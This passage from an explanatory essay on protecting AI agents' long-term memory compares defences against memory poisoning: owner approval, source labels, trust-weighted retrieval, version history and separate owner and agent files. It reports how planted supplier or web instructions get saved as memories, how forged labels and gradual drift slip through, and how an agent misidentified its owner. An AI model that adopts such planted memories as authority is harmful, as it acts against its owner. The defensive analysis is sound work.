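On average, the rule cut the share of malicious updates that were saved from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also stopped almost all the legitimate ones, mostly because the models wrote less. Sonnet 4.5 saved a slightly larger share of the malicious updates than of the legitimate ones. The rule was only a request, so some malicious updates could still get through without approval.

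An attentive owner could probably reduce the loss of learning by approving the legitimate updates. Hermes's approval setting allows this, but Nous Research also provides a command that approves every waiting save at once. A user who habitually runs that command gets little protection.

Even a careful owner may approve a false edit if she doesn't know the facts. She would reject a note that the bookshop gives refunds to anyone who asks, but might accept a false note that a supplier now delivers on Thursdays. She may also miss slow drift, because each small edit may look harmless. Owner approval also works only if the agent correctly identifies its owner, which one agent in *Agents of Chaos* failed to do.

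### Source labels

A source label records where a memory came from, so the software can treat a supplier's statement differently from the owner's. Zhan and colleagues had a model pick the message that best supported each memory. Software then looked up who had written that message and attached a label showing whether the memory could authorise an action. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while the success rate on legitimate tasks barely changed (39.7% to 40.0%). Success was low with or without labels, partly because tasks failed when the agent hadn't saved or retrieved the memory it needed.

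*Forget to Improve* (2026) found a similar benefit in small models that run on a user's own device. Planted instructions succeeded in nearly 80% of cases when memory scoring ignored the source of each memory, and in none when it included it. When the sources were forged, the instructions succeeded in up to 30% of cases.

Labels can do harm when the software uses them to decide which memories the model sees. Karunanidhi's product ranks memories partly by their similarity to the question, $s$, and partly by trust in their source, $t$. With weights $w_s$ and $w_t$, and everything else equal, a trusted memory (1) ranks above an untrusted one (2) if

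$$s_2-s_1<\frac{w_t(t_1-t_2)}{w_s}$$

At the product's default weights, the right-hand side was 0.175. The false statements were more similar to the questions by 0.32, so the trust term made no measurable difference. With a higher trust weight, the penalty for an untrusted source was 0.245 and $w_s$ was 0.45, so the right-hand side rose to $0.245/0.45\approx0.54$, which was enough to resist the false statements. In a test where most untrusted memories were harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%.

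But the same margin can exclude true statements. When the facts needed to answer 120 questions came from untrusted sources, the ranking excluded all of them, and accuracy was 4%. The bookshop agent gets most of the information it needs about orders and deliveries from customers and suppliers, and would lose much of it under such a ranking. Under Zhan and colleagues' scheme, it could still read a supplier's statement but not treat it as the owner's permission. Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, but has not built this.

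A label identifies a statement's source but doesn't show whether the statement is true, so it cannot catch an honest mistake by the owner. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, points out that labels can also get lost when an agent summarises outside text, because the summary can look like the agent's own writing and carry no record of its untrusted origin. A harness could give each summary the lowest trust level of anything in it, but Shah and Kathrotia note that a single web page would then make a whole day's summary untrusted. They suggest summarising trusted and untrusted text separately.

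OpenClaw is stricter. When its software draws memories from stored conversations, it leaves out web content, tool output and messages from anyone but the owner. This stops a supplier's message from becoming policy by that route, but it also leaves out useful facts, such as the supplier's new delivery day. The agent can still write either to a file directly.

### Version history

Version history doesn't slow the agent's learning, because every save takes effect immediately. It also doesn't prevent bad saves, and the agent acts on a faulty one until someone notices the fault. In the history, a false line that nobody has questioned looks like any other. If a stored note refers to a document outside the agent's files, that document can change without leaving a trace in their history.

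Restoring a file may not undo the influence of the text that was replaced, as in Tallam's experiment. That influence can also persist outside the agent's files, because a model's server may keep a processed form of earlier text to avoid processing it again. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on seven families of open models in which text from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the new request no longer contained it. Rebuilding the server's stored state fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions where the server keeps that state after the harness abandons an attempt.

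### Separate files for owner and agent

In Hermes, the user writes the persona and the agent writes its own notes. Claude Code divides rules and notes in a similar way. This division lets the agent save what it learns without changing the user's text. Users know where their own text is and can delete the agent's notes without losing it. The main drawback for the agent is that it cannot revise its own persona.

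The same model still receives all the files, however, so the agent's notes can work against the owner's persona text, as the swapped memories did in Alisch and colleagues' experiment. The division also doesn't show which of the agent's notes repeat a stranger's words, so the notes need source labels.

The bookshop owner could combine these remedies. She could lock the persona in software and keep every file under version control. The agent could save ordinary notes freely, but a note about refunds, returns or payments would count as permission only if it came from her or she approved it. The agent could then learn a new delivery day from a supplier's email without adopting the supplier's returns policy as the shop's own.
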